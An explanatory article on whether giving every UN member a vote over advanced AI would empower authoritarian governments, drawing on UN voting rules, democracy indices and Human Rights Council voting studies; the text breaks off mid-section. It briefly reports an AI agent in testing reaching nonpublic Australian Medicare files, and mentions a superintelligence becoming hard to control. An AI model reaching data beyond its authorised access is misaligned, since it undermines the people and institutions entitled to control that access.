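# Would giving every country a say over advanced AI empower authoritarian governments?

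## What are decision rights over AI, and who would hold them if every state had a vote?

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to set international rules for a technology that a few companies build and most of the world uses. Most developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are in the United States and China. Some diplomats, legislators and campaigners want all states to have a say in decisions about these systems. A common objection is that each state's seat would in practice go to its government, and many governments are authoritarian, in that their citizens cannot remove them in free and fair elections. The strength of that objection depends on what the states would decide, by what rules, and how many of the votes authoritarian governments would cast.

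### What a decision right is

A decision right over AI is formal authority to cast a vote that counts towards a binding decision about it, such as whether a developer may train, release or use a system. Consultation does not give a government this right, because a government can speak at a hearing and still have no vote on the outcome. Neither does a share in the benefits of AI, such as cheap access to models or money for data centres, because a country can receive it without influencing any decision.

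In September 2026, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was still testing had reached nonpublic files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, 2026). An Australian review later found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. Australia could protest afterwards, and it could go on buying OpenAI's products. A decision right would have given it a vote beforehand on the conditions under which a company may test such agents.

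The phrase "a seat at the table" tends to blur the difference between being consulted and having a vote. Secretary-General António Guterres promised every country a seat at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, had recommended a scientific panel to build common understanding, a policy dialogue to find common ground, and a fund and a training network to spread the benefits. None of these would give a state a vote on what a developer may do. The report also found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven rich democracies were party to all of them. The excluded countries mostly missed out on consultation,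 since six of the initiatives were declarations or sets of principles and the seventh was the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

### Which decisions states could share

The first decision about an AI system is which values to train it to follow. These values determine what it refuses to do, how it handles political and religious questions, and which country's law it defers to when users in different countries want different things. Developers currently make this decision, within any limits their governments set.

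States could also vote on limits to training, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a single system, or a pause once a system crosses some threshold of dangerous ability. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 leaders signed. Among other things, it asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, support verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed. Convening states would still be a weaker power than ordering a pause.

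A separate decision is whether to release a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, and according to Biometric Update, nobody can recall the weights once they have left the developer's control. States could therefore reverse a vote against release later, but not a vote in favour.

Deployment decisions cover who may use a system, where and for what. One government has already made such a decision for the whole world, more or less by accident. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, another American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Countries whose hospitals or ministries relied on those models had no part in the decision.

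Another decision right is inspection, which covers who may examine a model or a data centre, how much access they get, and who sees the findings. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards in September 2026 and, on verification, pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. Finally, any such body has to decide which states may join, who speaks for them, and whether the others can suspend them. These membership rules determine who holds all the other rights.

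### How the votes would count

A recent UN vote is useful for comparing voting rules. On 25 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian report, gives 42. Russia drafted the text with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. It calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes monopoly by a few companies and states, but does not cover military uses. The full Assembly will consider the draft in December. If adopted, it would be a non-binding recommendation.

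The committee works by one state, one vote. India's 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu's ten thousand or so weigh the same. A simple majority of those voting yes or no is enough, and abstentions drop out of the sum, which is how 79 states, about two-fifths of the UN's 193 members, carried the draft. (The number of eligible voters is sometimes lower than 193. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter a state whose unpaid dues reach two full years' contributions loses its Assembly vote.)

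The Charter requires a two-thirds majority for the Assembly's "important questions". Under that rule, the same draft would have failed, because 79 of 136 votes is 58 percent. A two-thirds rule also allows a blocking minority. If all 193 members vote, 65 states can defeat a proposal by voting against it.

A text passes by consensus when no state objects strongly enough to force a vote. The Assembly created its AI panel and the Global Dialogue this way in August 2025. Consensus requires wording that every state can tolerate, and CSIS called that resolution a "minimum common denominator" outcome. The Russian draft could not have passed by consensus, given American and European objections.

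Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. In the International Monetary Fund, where votes roughly follow the size of economies, the United States has about a sixth of the total. An AI body could weight votes by population, financial contribution or computing power, and each choice would favor different countries.

A veto lets a named member stop a decision alone, as any of the five permanent members can in the Security Council. Under consensus, every member has this power. If the United States had held a veto in the Second Committee, its objection alone would have blocked the Russian draft.

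### A vote without enforcement

None of these rules specifies who would make a developer comply. The data centres, engineers and companies are on some government's territory, and if that government refuses to act, a vote to pause training only expresses an opinion. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. China speaks warmly of UN governance, but neither country signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Many analysts think a global standards body would have little effect without the backing of both, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account that draws on *Wall Street Journal* interviews.

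Even a treaty would leave decision rights over AI partly unsettled. According to Biometric Update, Singapore's proposed convention leaves open whether one country would have to accept another's evaluation of a model, and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

This weakens the objection, because authoritarian governments could outvote the United States and still change nothing in California. But it doesn't remove the objection, because a government can apply a rule to citizens on its own territory and cite the vote as its authority, even if the rule can't be enforced against the countries that build frontier AI.

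### What exists in December 2026

No body that includes every country can make binding rules for AI developers. The binding rules that exist are regional or national, such as the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models. The UN has two bodies on AI, but neither has decision rights to give to states.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and can warn about a dangerous AI system, but it cannot order anyone to stop building it. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, over American objections, and they publish a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chair the panel, which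 may also brief the Assembly up to twice a year. Its first, preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and identified risks including cyberattacks, misinformation and a "superintelligence" that could become difficult to control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society, limited to civilian AI. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, with representatives of 170 countries and more than 4,000 participants, according to Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. The Dialogue produces summaries and does not negotiate text. According to Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, those summaries feed consultations among governments, which inform a review of the Global Digital Compact,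 the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies. He expects the review between October 2027 and August 2028. Member states could then open talks on a legal instrument or end the UN's work on AI.

Before that, the General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, and the second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. China is also promoting its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. A universal body with binding votes would therefore have to be built from scratch or grow out of that review, and who would fill its seats is still hypothetical.

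### How many of the votes would be authoritarian

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg publishes the most detailed count of democracies and autocracies. Its researchers ask thousands of country experts to score elections, courts, media and civil society, then sort countries into four types. In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose their executive in multiparty elections. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they fall short of the democratic standard because they are not fair enough or because freedom of expression and association is too limited. Electoral democracies meet that standard, and liberal democracies also have courts and legislatures that restrain the executive. The line between electoral autocracies and electoral democracies matters most here, because it roughly separates countries where citizens can remove their government at a fair election from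 countries where they cannot.

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies, 35 of them closed, and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74 percent of the world's people, or about 6 billion, lived in the autocracies. The 92 include Somaliland, Zanzibar, Hong Kong, the West Bank and Gaza, which V-Dem scores separately but which have no UN seats of their own. Without them, 87 of the General Assembly's 193 members, or 45 percent, have authoritarian governments. Taiwan and Kosovo, which V-Dem counts as democracies, are not members either, so 85 members are democracies. V-Dem's table omits the remaining 21 members, nearly all very small states.

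These totals are uncertain. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries in a grey zone, where measurement error could put them on either side of the line between democracy and autocracy, and give a range of 84 to 105 autocracies. That range corresponds to 80 to 100 UN seats, and a majority of the full membership is 97. Authoritarian governments therefore probably fall a little short of a majority, though there is a small chance they have one. On any estimate, they have well over the 65 votes needed to block a two-thirds decision.

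That arithmetic holds only if autocracies vote together, and they often don't. V-Dem classifies Russia, Ukraine and Singapore, whose foreign minister proposed the safeguards convention, as electoral autocracies.

Freedom House, an American organisation that has rated countries for decades, is a useful check because it measures something slightly different. According to its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), its staff give each country up to 100 points across 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, and sort countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. The scores are meant to reflect the rights people have in practice, so abuses by armed groups can lower a country's score as well as abuses by its government.

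| | V-Dem, autocracies | Freedom House, Not Free |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 92 (87 in the UN) | about 59 of 195 |
| Share of countries | 45% of UN members | 30% |
| Share of world population | 74% | 40% (2024) |

The 30 percent comes from bne IntelliNews' *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*, and the population figure from Freedom House's edition of a year earlier. Much of the gap arises because Freedom House has a middle category for mixed cases, while V-Dem counts each of them as either a democracy or an autocracy. On the narrower question of whether a country is an electoral democracy, Freedom House counts 106 of 195 countries as passing, according to Democracy Without Borders (2026). The other 89 are 46 percent of the total, almost exactly V-Dem's share.

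Freedom House scores India at 62 and Hungary at 65 and rates both Partly Free, while V-Dem classifies both as electoral autocracies. Under one state, one vote, the disagreement over India affects one vote out of 193. It matters much more if votes are weighted by population, because counting India's 1.4 billion people on the democratic side would cut V-Dem's estimate of the share of people living in autocracies from 74 percent to about 57. Anyone who proposes weighting global votes by population to make them fairer therefore has to settle how to classify India first, and on V-Dem's figures the change would still give authoritarian governments a larger share of the vote than they have now.

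## What is the objection, and who makes it?

Opponents of a universal vote on AI often compress their case into one sentence: dictators would get a say. That sentence packs together several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. When a state votes in an international body, its government casts the vote.
2. Many governments are authoritarian.
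3. A vote over AI would give a government leverage that it could use.
4. Authoritarian governments would use that leverage to repress their own citizens or to obstruct safety measures.
5. Some other feasible arrangement would do less harm.

The conclusion is that some states should not have a vote over advanced AI.

Few people dispute premises 1 and 2, which are matters of fact. In existing international bodies, governments cast their countries' votes, though the founders of a new body could choose differently. V-Dem counts 87 of the UN's 193 members as autocracies. Premise 3 is also a matter of fact, but whether it is true depends on the body. A vote in the General Assembly gives a government very little leverage over a developer in California, while a vote in a body that could halt a training run would give it a great deal. Premise 4 is a prediction that nobody can check directly, because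 no such body exists. But the same governments have sat on other UN bodies for decades, and their conduct there is evidence.

Premise 4 also combines two harms, repression and obstruction, that work differently. Repression falls on a government's own citizens, and the government may not need a vote to carry it out, because it already controls the police, the courts and often the telephone networks. Repression counts against universal voting only if a vote would add to those powers. Obstruction affects everyone and depends directly on votes, since 65 states could defeat a safety measure under a two-thirds rule.

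The conclusion depends on premise 5, which compares alternatives. Someone could accept that nearly half the seats would go to authoritarian governments and still prefer that to the present arrangement, in which a few companies and two governments, one of them already authoritarian, make most of the decisions.

The word "authoritarian" is harder to apply than the list makes it look. *How Authoritarian Value Systems Undermine Global AI Governance* (Diya, 2024), a brief for a Canadian think tank, treats authoritarianism as a set of values found in liberal societies as well as autocratic ones. Diya also says autocratic practices spread through multilateral bodies. Her view supports part of the objection, but it implies that excluding certain governments would remove only some of the problem.

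### From the internet to AI

The objection predates the current quarrel over AI. In July 2024 a UN advisory board was still finishing its proposals for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, wrote in an article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, that the United States and its allies feared UN involvement "could open the door to China and autocratic control". (The opinions were her own and not the think tank's.)

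Her evidence came from internet governance. About a decade earlier, Russia and China had teamed up with authoritarian Arab governments at a Dubai meeting of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. The United States, Europe, Japan and others worked together to keep the existing system, in which governments share decisions with companies, engineers and civil society. The episode is decent evidence that authoritarian governments will use a UN body to seek more control over a technology, but by her own account the democracies kept the system they wanted.

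Much of the article is instead about secrecy at UN headquarters. Alexander complained that the board had published interim recommendations two months after it began work, and that its main proposals had appeared in the draft Global Digital Compact before it had finished debating them. She also criticised the "silence procedure", under which a text is adopted unless a government objects. Better procedures could fix these problems without taking away any country's seat. The panel and the Dialogue that the Assembly later created have no power over developers, so the "power grab" she warned of has not happened so far.

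### The vote of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the scientific panel. The United States asked for the recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members do not appear in the tally. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

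The American delegation invoked sovereignty and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. It said the UN should stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The objection most relevant here, reported by the Associated Press in Newsday (2026), came from Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US Mission. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and accused those regimes of wanting to impose "controlled surveillance societies". She proposed instead that "like-minded nations" cooperate on AI development that reflects their shared values.

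Lovelace's sentence covers most of the argument: the authoritarian governments, how they would use their influence, and an alternative arrangement. It doesn't show how the panel would give them leverage, since the panel only writes reports. António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for it, and the final list included two Americans and two Chinese. A defender of the American position could reply that advisory bodies tend to acquire powers, and that the review of the Global Digital Compact could lead to talks on a legal instrument. That is a stronger reason to object to a proposal for new powers than to the reports.

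Ukraine, which has more cause than most countries to fear Russian influence, had a narrower objection. Its delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, alleging that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

### A version that starts from AGI

The most developed version of the objection appeared in late January 2026, 17 days before the vote, in *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note does not define artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the term usually means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do.

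Forethought argues that if engineers can make such a system reliably follow a chosen set of instructions, the board of the first project to build one would decide what those instructions are. If AI then improved AI fast enough, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, the project would soon have systems far beyond anyone else's. It could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm rivals and stop others from building the same thing. The project would then in effect be a world government, and its board would be voting on how to run the world. Forethought calls this scenario speculative but says that nobody can rule it out on present evidence.

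In that scenario, the leverage in premise 3 is enormous by assumption. Forethought concludes that the project should belong to several democratic governments, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary, with fixed and weighted votes. Forethought gives three reasons for not including every country.

One reason against global democratic control is feasibility. It would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pushing hard for it might lead the United States to go ahead alone, which Forethought thinks could end in something like autocracy. This reason has little to do with authoritarian members, since it would apply just as well if every country were a democracy.

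Forethought also argues that the moral gain from including everyone is smaller than it looks. Most of the beings whose interests are at stake do not exist yet, so neither arrangement represents them. It adds that going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented multiplies the number by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. Ratios may be a sensible measure if the aim is to include a wide range of moral outlooks, since a few hundred million people already hold many different ones. But if each person has a claim to a say, the right measure is the number of people added, and the second step matters more because it adds more than seven billion.

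The last reason is the risk of authoritarianism. As evidence, Forethought cites a survey of how willing people in different countries are to accept a strong leader or military rule. The survey measures citizens' opinions, so it would also count against giving votes to peoples instead of governments.

Forethought wants countries outside the project to receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, though it remains reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. Its concern is that a country that fears domination might steal the model, cut corners on safety in a race to catch up, or attack the project's facilities. This concession bears on premise 5, because it means that excluding authoritarian governments is also dangerous.

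Forethought published the note as work in progress, from a line of research its writer does not plan to continue, and calls the implications "weakly held". The note claims only that taking the world-government scenario seriously makes a coalition of democracies more desirable than it would otherwise be, and says it has not weighed all the other considerations. It does not imply that authoritarian governments should have no vote on, say, a body that sets testing standards.

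### The case for including every state

Guterres gave the opposing view in Shanghai in July 2026, at the launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include Russia and Laos. He said a technology that will shape humanity's future "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Critics of universal voting could cite the setting as strong support for their objection.

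But the demand for inclusion comes from democracies too. At the February vote, Uruguay's delegate spoke for the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, and for China. She asked for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping the rules. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers in the Assembly's annual debate raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

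The UN High-level Advisory Body counted 118 countries outside all seven main AI initiatives, which is the best evidence that regime type doesn't explain who gets left out. Even if all 87 of V-Dem's autocracies in the UN were among the 118, 31 countries would remain. At most 21 of those could be the small states that V-Dem's table omits, so on these counts at least ten democracies had no part in any of the seven. The number is higher if any autocracy took part in one. A rule excluding authoritarian governments would not bring those democracies in.

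Another argument for including every country is effectiveness. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI held that governance has to be global to prevent arms races, stop countries competing by lowering standards, and respond to incidents that cross borders. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, add that national rules struggle to control a technology whose effects no country can escape. If they are right, a rule made without authoritarian governments would not cover some of the places where dangerous systems could appear. This argument may be right even though authoritarian governments have an obvious interest in it.

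Refusing a government a seat also removes the only formal channel through which its people are represented. If every government that V-Dem counts as an autocracy were left out, the governments of roughly a quarter of humanity would make decisions that affect everyone. An unelected government can still share interests with its citizens. It may want its hospitals to keep access to a model after a supplier switches it off, or want warning of an AI-enabled cyberattack, and its vote on those matters could serve them well. But its interests may conflict with theirs over how a model should answer questions about the government, and they have no election in which to correct it. Exclusion therefore probably harms citizens most in decisions about access and safety, and least in decisions about rules for political speech.

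### Sincere, convenient, or both

A country that builds frontier AI and wants no outside limits on it can use the objection to reject a universal body in the name of other people's freedom while protecting its own freedom to act. A sincere objector could make the same argument, so evidence of motive has to come from how countries act when a choice involves authoritarian influence or outside limits, but not both.

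One test of an objector's sincerity is whether it would accept binding limits from a body with only democratic members. Another is whether it names terms, such as membership conditions or voting rules, on which it would join a wider one. A sincere objector would also turn down profitable sales of surveillance technology to authoritarian governments, and would keep its distance from them even when they vote its way.

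The United States under the Trump administration does badly on the tests for which there is evidence. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted for informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 according to the United Nations record. The United States voted no with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. It had backed a similar resolution in 2024, when the UN had the same members but the United States had a different administration. It said it changed its vote because the text risked leading to global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

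The reasons have varied too. In the same month as the panel vote, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI because of "bureaucracies and centralised control", as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported. In September, according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026), he told the Security Council that there was no reason to constrain American AI with "new global governance structures", and he made no exception for democratic ones. He said other countries should legislate for their own people, advice that authoritarian governments would welcome. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, written by researchers who worked on a Freedom House report, warns that state investment in national AI may enable censorship and surveillance, particularly in authoritarian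 states.

When Russia's draft came to a vote in November 2026, with North Korea among its sponsors, the United States had an ideal opportunity to repeat Lovelace's warning. But the reason EconoTimes reported for the US objection was that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The short news report may have left out other reasons. Opposition to all outside authority can also be sincere, but it is a principle about sovereignty and would apply equally to a body made up of Canada, Japan and Norway.

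Not everyone who plainly cares about repression draws the American conclusion. *AI governance*, in CIVICUS Lens, a global civil society alliance's publication, raises concerns about AI surveillance and also faults the United States for undermining multilateral cooperation. Showing that the objection is convenient for Washington would not refute any of its premises, because a self-interested speaker can be right about Russia or China.

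The argument for inclusion needs the same scrutiny. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that after the November vote Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, praised countries that refuse to let "a handful of states and corporations" dictate their digital future. His language was much like Guterres's. Yet Russia's draft leaves out military AI, and Russia had voted against discussing that subject in Geneva. Consenting to inspections of its own data centres would be a better sign that Russia wants shared rules and not just fewer American ones.

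## What happened when rights-abusing governments sat on the UN's human rights bodies?

Since 1946, governments on the UN's human rights bodies have judged how other governments treat their citizens, and governments that jail and torture their critics have held seats the whole time. This record is the closest available test of the prediction that authoritarian governments would misuse a vote over AI. It is a harsh test because few subjects give such governments a stronger motive to abuse their seats.

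### From the Commission to the Council

The first of these bodies was the UN Commission on Human Rights, which had 53 member governments in its last years. In January 2003 it was the African states' turn to supply the chair, and they nominated Libya, which Muammar Gaddafi had ruled since 1969 without a competitive election. Chairs were normally chosen by general agreement, but the United States demanded a vote, which Libya won with 33 in favor, 3 against and 17 abstentions. A chair mostly runs meetings, so the practical damage was small, but the choice gave the Commission's critics an obvious example to cite. In May 2004 Sudan won another term on the Commission while its army and allied militias were driving people out of Darfur.

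In 2005, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan concluded that states were joining the UN Commission on Human Rights "to protect themselves against criticism or to criticise others" (quoted in Jordaan 2021, *Worthy of membership?*). He wanted a smaller body whose members would each need the support of two-thirds of the General Assembly.

In March 2006 the Assembly replaced the Commission with the Human Rights Council, which was easier to join than the body Annan had proposed. A candidate needs an absolute majority of the Assembly, now 97 votes. The Council's 47 seats are divided among the UN's regional groups: 13 for Africa, 13 for Asia and the Pacific, 8 for Latin America and the Caribbean, 7 for Western states and 6 for Eastern Europe. Members serve three-year terms and must step down for at least a year after two terms in a row. Under the founding resolution, Assembly members are meant to consider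 each candidate's contribution to human rights and its pledges. They can also suspend a Council member for gross and systematic violations by a two-thirds vote, not counting abstentions. The United States voted against the resolution because it doubted that the Council would be better than the Commission.

### Elections without a choice

On 13 October 2026 the Assembly filled 15 Council seats. For the second year running, each regional group had nominated exactly as many countries as it had vacancies. AP's *Human rights groups criticize uncontested election of 15 countries* lists Burundi, Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia as the African winners, and Japan, Jordan, Kuwait and Nepal as those from Asia and the Pacific. Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Uruguay, Germany, Ireland, Moldova and Ukraine took the other seats.

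States have a duty to weigh each candidate's record, but that doesn't help them pick another country if none is running. Four African countries ran for four African seats, so a delegate who thought Burundi unfit could only leave its name off the ballot. Burundi received 160 votes, the fewest of the 15, according to CIVICUS's *The UN Human Rights Council at 20* (2026). At most 33 states withheld their support, and keeping Burundi out would have required 97 to do so. CIVICUS gives Burundi its worst rating for civic freedoms and describes extrajudicial killings, disappearances and torture there.

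The regional groups prefer to settle privately whose turn it is, much as the African states did with the Commission's chair. Only the first election, in 2006, was contested in every region. CIVICUS counts five elections since then with no contest in any region. *Uncontested vote lands 15 new States at the UN Human Rights Council* (2026), from ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders, counts six. The two differ over 2008, when CIVICUS found contests in three regions.

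When a region has more candidates than seats, a bad human rights record can keep a country from winning one. In 2020 Saudi Arabia came last of five candidates for the four Asia-Pacific seats. Russia tried to return in 2023, the year after the Assembly suspended it, but received only 83 votes and lost to Albania and Bulgaria. China did win a seat in the 2020 election, though, so competition seems to work better against governments with fewer allies.

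By CIVICUS's ratings, the members elected in October 2026 are slightly better than those they replace. Three of the 15 have open civic space, compared with one in the outgoing group. Only Burundi is in the worst category, while the outgoing group also had China and Cuba in it. Those two are leaving because they have served two terms in a row, a limit that applies regardless of a country's human rights record, and CIVICUS expects both to stand again in 2027.

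### Does a government's record at home predict its votes?

Most Human Rights Council resolutions pass without a recorded vote. Lang and Steinert (2025), in *The Illiberal Challenge to the Liberal International Order*, found recorded votes on only 485 of more than 1,500 resolutions from 2006 to 2023. Studies of voting therefore cover only the minority of resolutions on which some government was willing to disagree openly.

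In *The Politics of Shame*, Lebovic and Voeten (2006) studied how the UN Commission on Human Rights treated individual countries from 1977 to 2001. States with good records at home were significantly more likely to support resolutions condemning other governments' abuses. They also found that after the Cold War the Commission chose its targets based less on power politics and more on who was committing violations. Its choice of targets was therefore improving in the years just before its membership discredited it.

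Hug and Lukács (2014), in *Preferences or blocs?*, studied contested votes in the Council's first four years. Using a method that political scientists developed for parliaments, they placed each member on a scale according to how it voted, then tested whether belonging to a group explained anything more. Governments with poor human rights records had introduced the controversial proposals. EU members voted very differently from governments that violated rights, and each state's own preferences explained votes better than its bloc did. They concluded that the Commission's problems had come back.

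Lang and Steinert have the largest body of evidence that a government's repression at home predicts how it votes at the UN. They analysed 16,004 votes cast up to 2020. For each government, they used a score for how far it refrains from torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. They then scored each resolution by the average record of its sponsors, so a text from Norway and Costa Rica would rate higher than one from Burundi. States tended to support resolutions whose sponsors had human rights records similar to their own. The model, which also allows for lasting differences between countries, accounts for about two-fifths of the variation in votes.

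Scoring a resolution by its sponsors makes the finding partly circular, since a government may back a text simply because its allies wrote it. The researchers therefore also scored each text by how closely its language matched the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found the same pattern, which makes the result more convincing. The result still covers only a narrow group of rights, because the score for governments leaves out economic rights and freedom of speech.

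Boockmann and Dreher (2011) reached a different conclusion from about 13,000 General Assembly votes between 1980 and 2002. According to Jordaan's summary, they found that rights to democratic participation affected how a country voted, but its human rights record did not. Its region mattered a great deal. Governments that abused rights tended to vote for human rights resolutions if most others in their region respected rights, and governments that respected rights tended to vote against them if most others in their region did not. Most other studies agree with Lang and Steinert. But if regional pressure is this strong, a rule that judges governments one at a time would miss part of what decides their votes.

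Jordaan's own comparison shows the risk of judging a single country by the average. He compared how Rwanda and South Africa voted on the Council from 2017 to 2019. South Africa has free elections and independent courts, while Rwanda's government uses torture and unfair trials against its opponents. He counted only votes on which at least three members differed from the rest, and left out resolutions on Israel, which he thought too politicised to measure a commitment to human rights.

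On 12 countries that came before the Council, Rwanda took the stronger position on human rights in six cases and South Africa in one, and they were level in five. On nine questions of civil and political rights, Rwanda did better on four and South Africa on one, and they were level on four. In 2017, for instance, Russia and China proposed five amendments to weaken a resolution protecting human rights defenders. Rwanda opposed four and abstained on one, while South Africa abstained on all five.

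Jordaan thinks the most convincing explanation is that Rwanda's rulers want to keep Western governments from siding with the opposition at home. Rwanda was also feuding with Burundi, one of the countries under investigation. Neither motive is admirable, but Rwanda's vote counted the same. Two countries over three years can't overturn studies of thousands of votes, and Rwanda was unusual among African members. Still, in this case, a rule admitting only governments with good records at home would have kept the less helpful of the two members and excluded Rwanda.

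### Elected governments that drift, and money that moves votes

Sorting countries into democracies and autocracies misses those undergoing democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts and civil liberties. Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2023), in *Trojan horses in liberal international organizations?*, studied Human Rights Council votes from 2006 to 2021 and found that backsliding states were more likely than others to vote against resolutions that named a particular country. They argue that these governments expect to be criticised next. The 14 backsliding members they identified include Brazil, Hungary, India, Poland and the Philippines, most of which joined the UN's human rights bodies with better reputations than they have now.

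*Coordinated Contestation*, a later working paper by Meyerrose and Nooruddin, examined 22,911 votes on 488 resolutions up to 2023. It identified how the majority of long-standing autocracies voted on each resolution and checked which other members voted the same way, counting abstentions as no votes. Backsliding states sided with the autocracies about 65 percent of the time, and 57 percent of the time on contentious resolutions, where at least three-quarters of the established democracies opposed the autocratic majority. Backsliding states were still significantly more likely to vote with the autocracies than were other young democracies that had not backslid.

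A figure of 57 percent means that these governments' votes can still be won. The category is also loose. The working paper counts a country as backsliding until its democracy score returns to its level before the decline, which puts Slovenia and South Korea on the same list as Venezuela. (The United States met the definition from 2016 to 2023, but the paper excludes it because its subject is opposition to American leadership.) By this definition, the number of backsliding countries on the 47-member Council has ranged from 3 to 16. A test applied only on entry would miss countries that backslide after joining.

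Some governments may vote with an authoritarian power because they need its money. Lang and Steinert tested whether members were more likely to vote yes when China did, after allowing for each member's human rights record and the content of the resolution. They found no link among members that received little or no Chinese aid, but they did find one among large recipients, and it was strong among countries that had received a Chinese bailout in the same year. In their simpler model, a yes from China raised the chance of a yes by 42 percentage points more among bailed-out countries than among others. When they compared votes on the same resolution, the difference shrank to 14 points. Visits by Chinese leaders, Confucius Institutes and membership of China's Belt and Road programme made no detectable difference.

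The researchers do not claim that the money caused the votes, and a government that already agrees with China may find it easier to get a loan. Earlier studies of other UN bodies found that Western donors have used aid in the same way. But the finding means that the number of authoritarian governments in a body is a poor guide to how many votes an authoritarian power can gather.

China has also tried to change what the Council talks about. Its first resolution as sole sponsor, in 2017, presented development as a contribution to all human rights, and later ones promoted "mutually beneficial cooperation". Lang and Steinert used a computer to sort the texts of resolutions that went to a vote into 20 topics. The topic closest to China's own resolutions, full of words like "dialogue" and "cooperation", became steadily more common after 2013. The death penalty, which China would rather not discuss,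 became less common after 2015. This is weaker evidence than the votes, since China's language could have spread for many reasons and the two topics are only a small part of the Council's work. The fall in support for resolutions on individual countries, which also began around 2013, is better established. Lang and Steinert attribute it to members changing how they voted, not to changes in membership.

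### What the Council refused and what it approved

On 6 October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against even holding a debate about Xinjiang, a region of China. The UN's human rights office had just documented serious abuses there against Uyghurs and other Muslims, and had said that these might amount to crimes against humanity.

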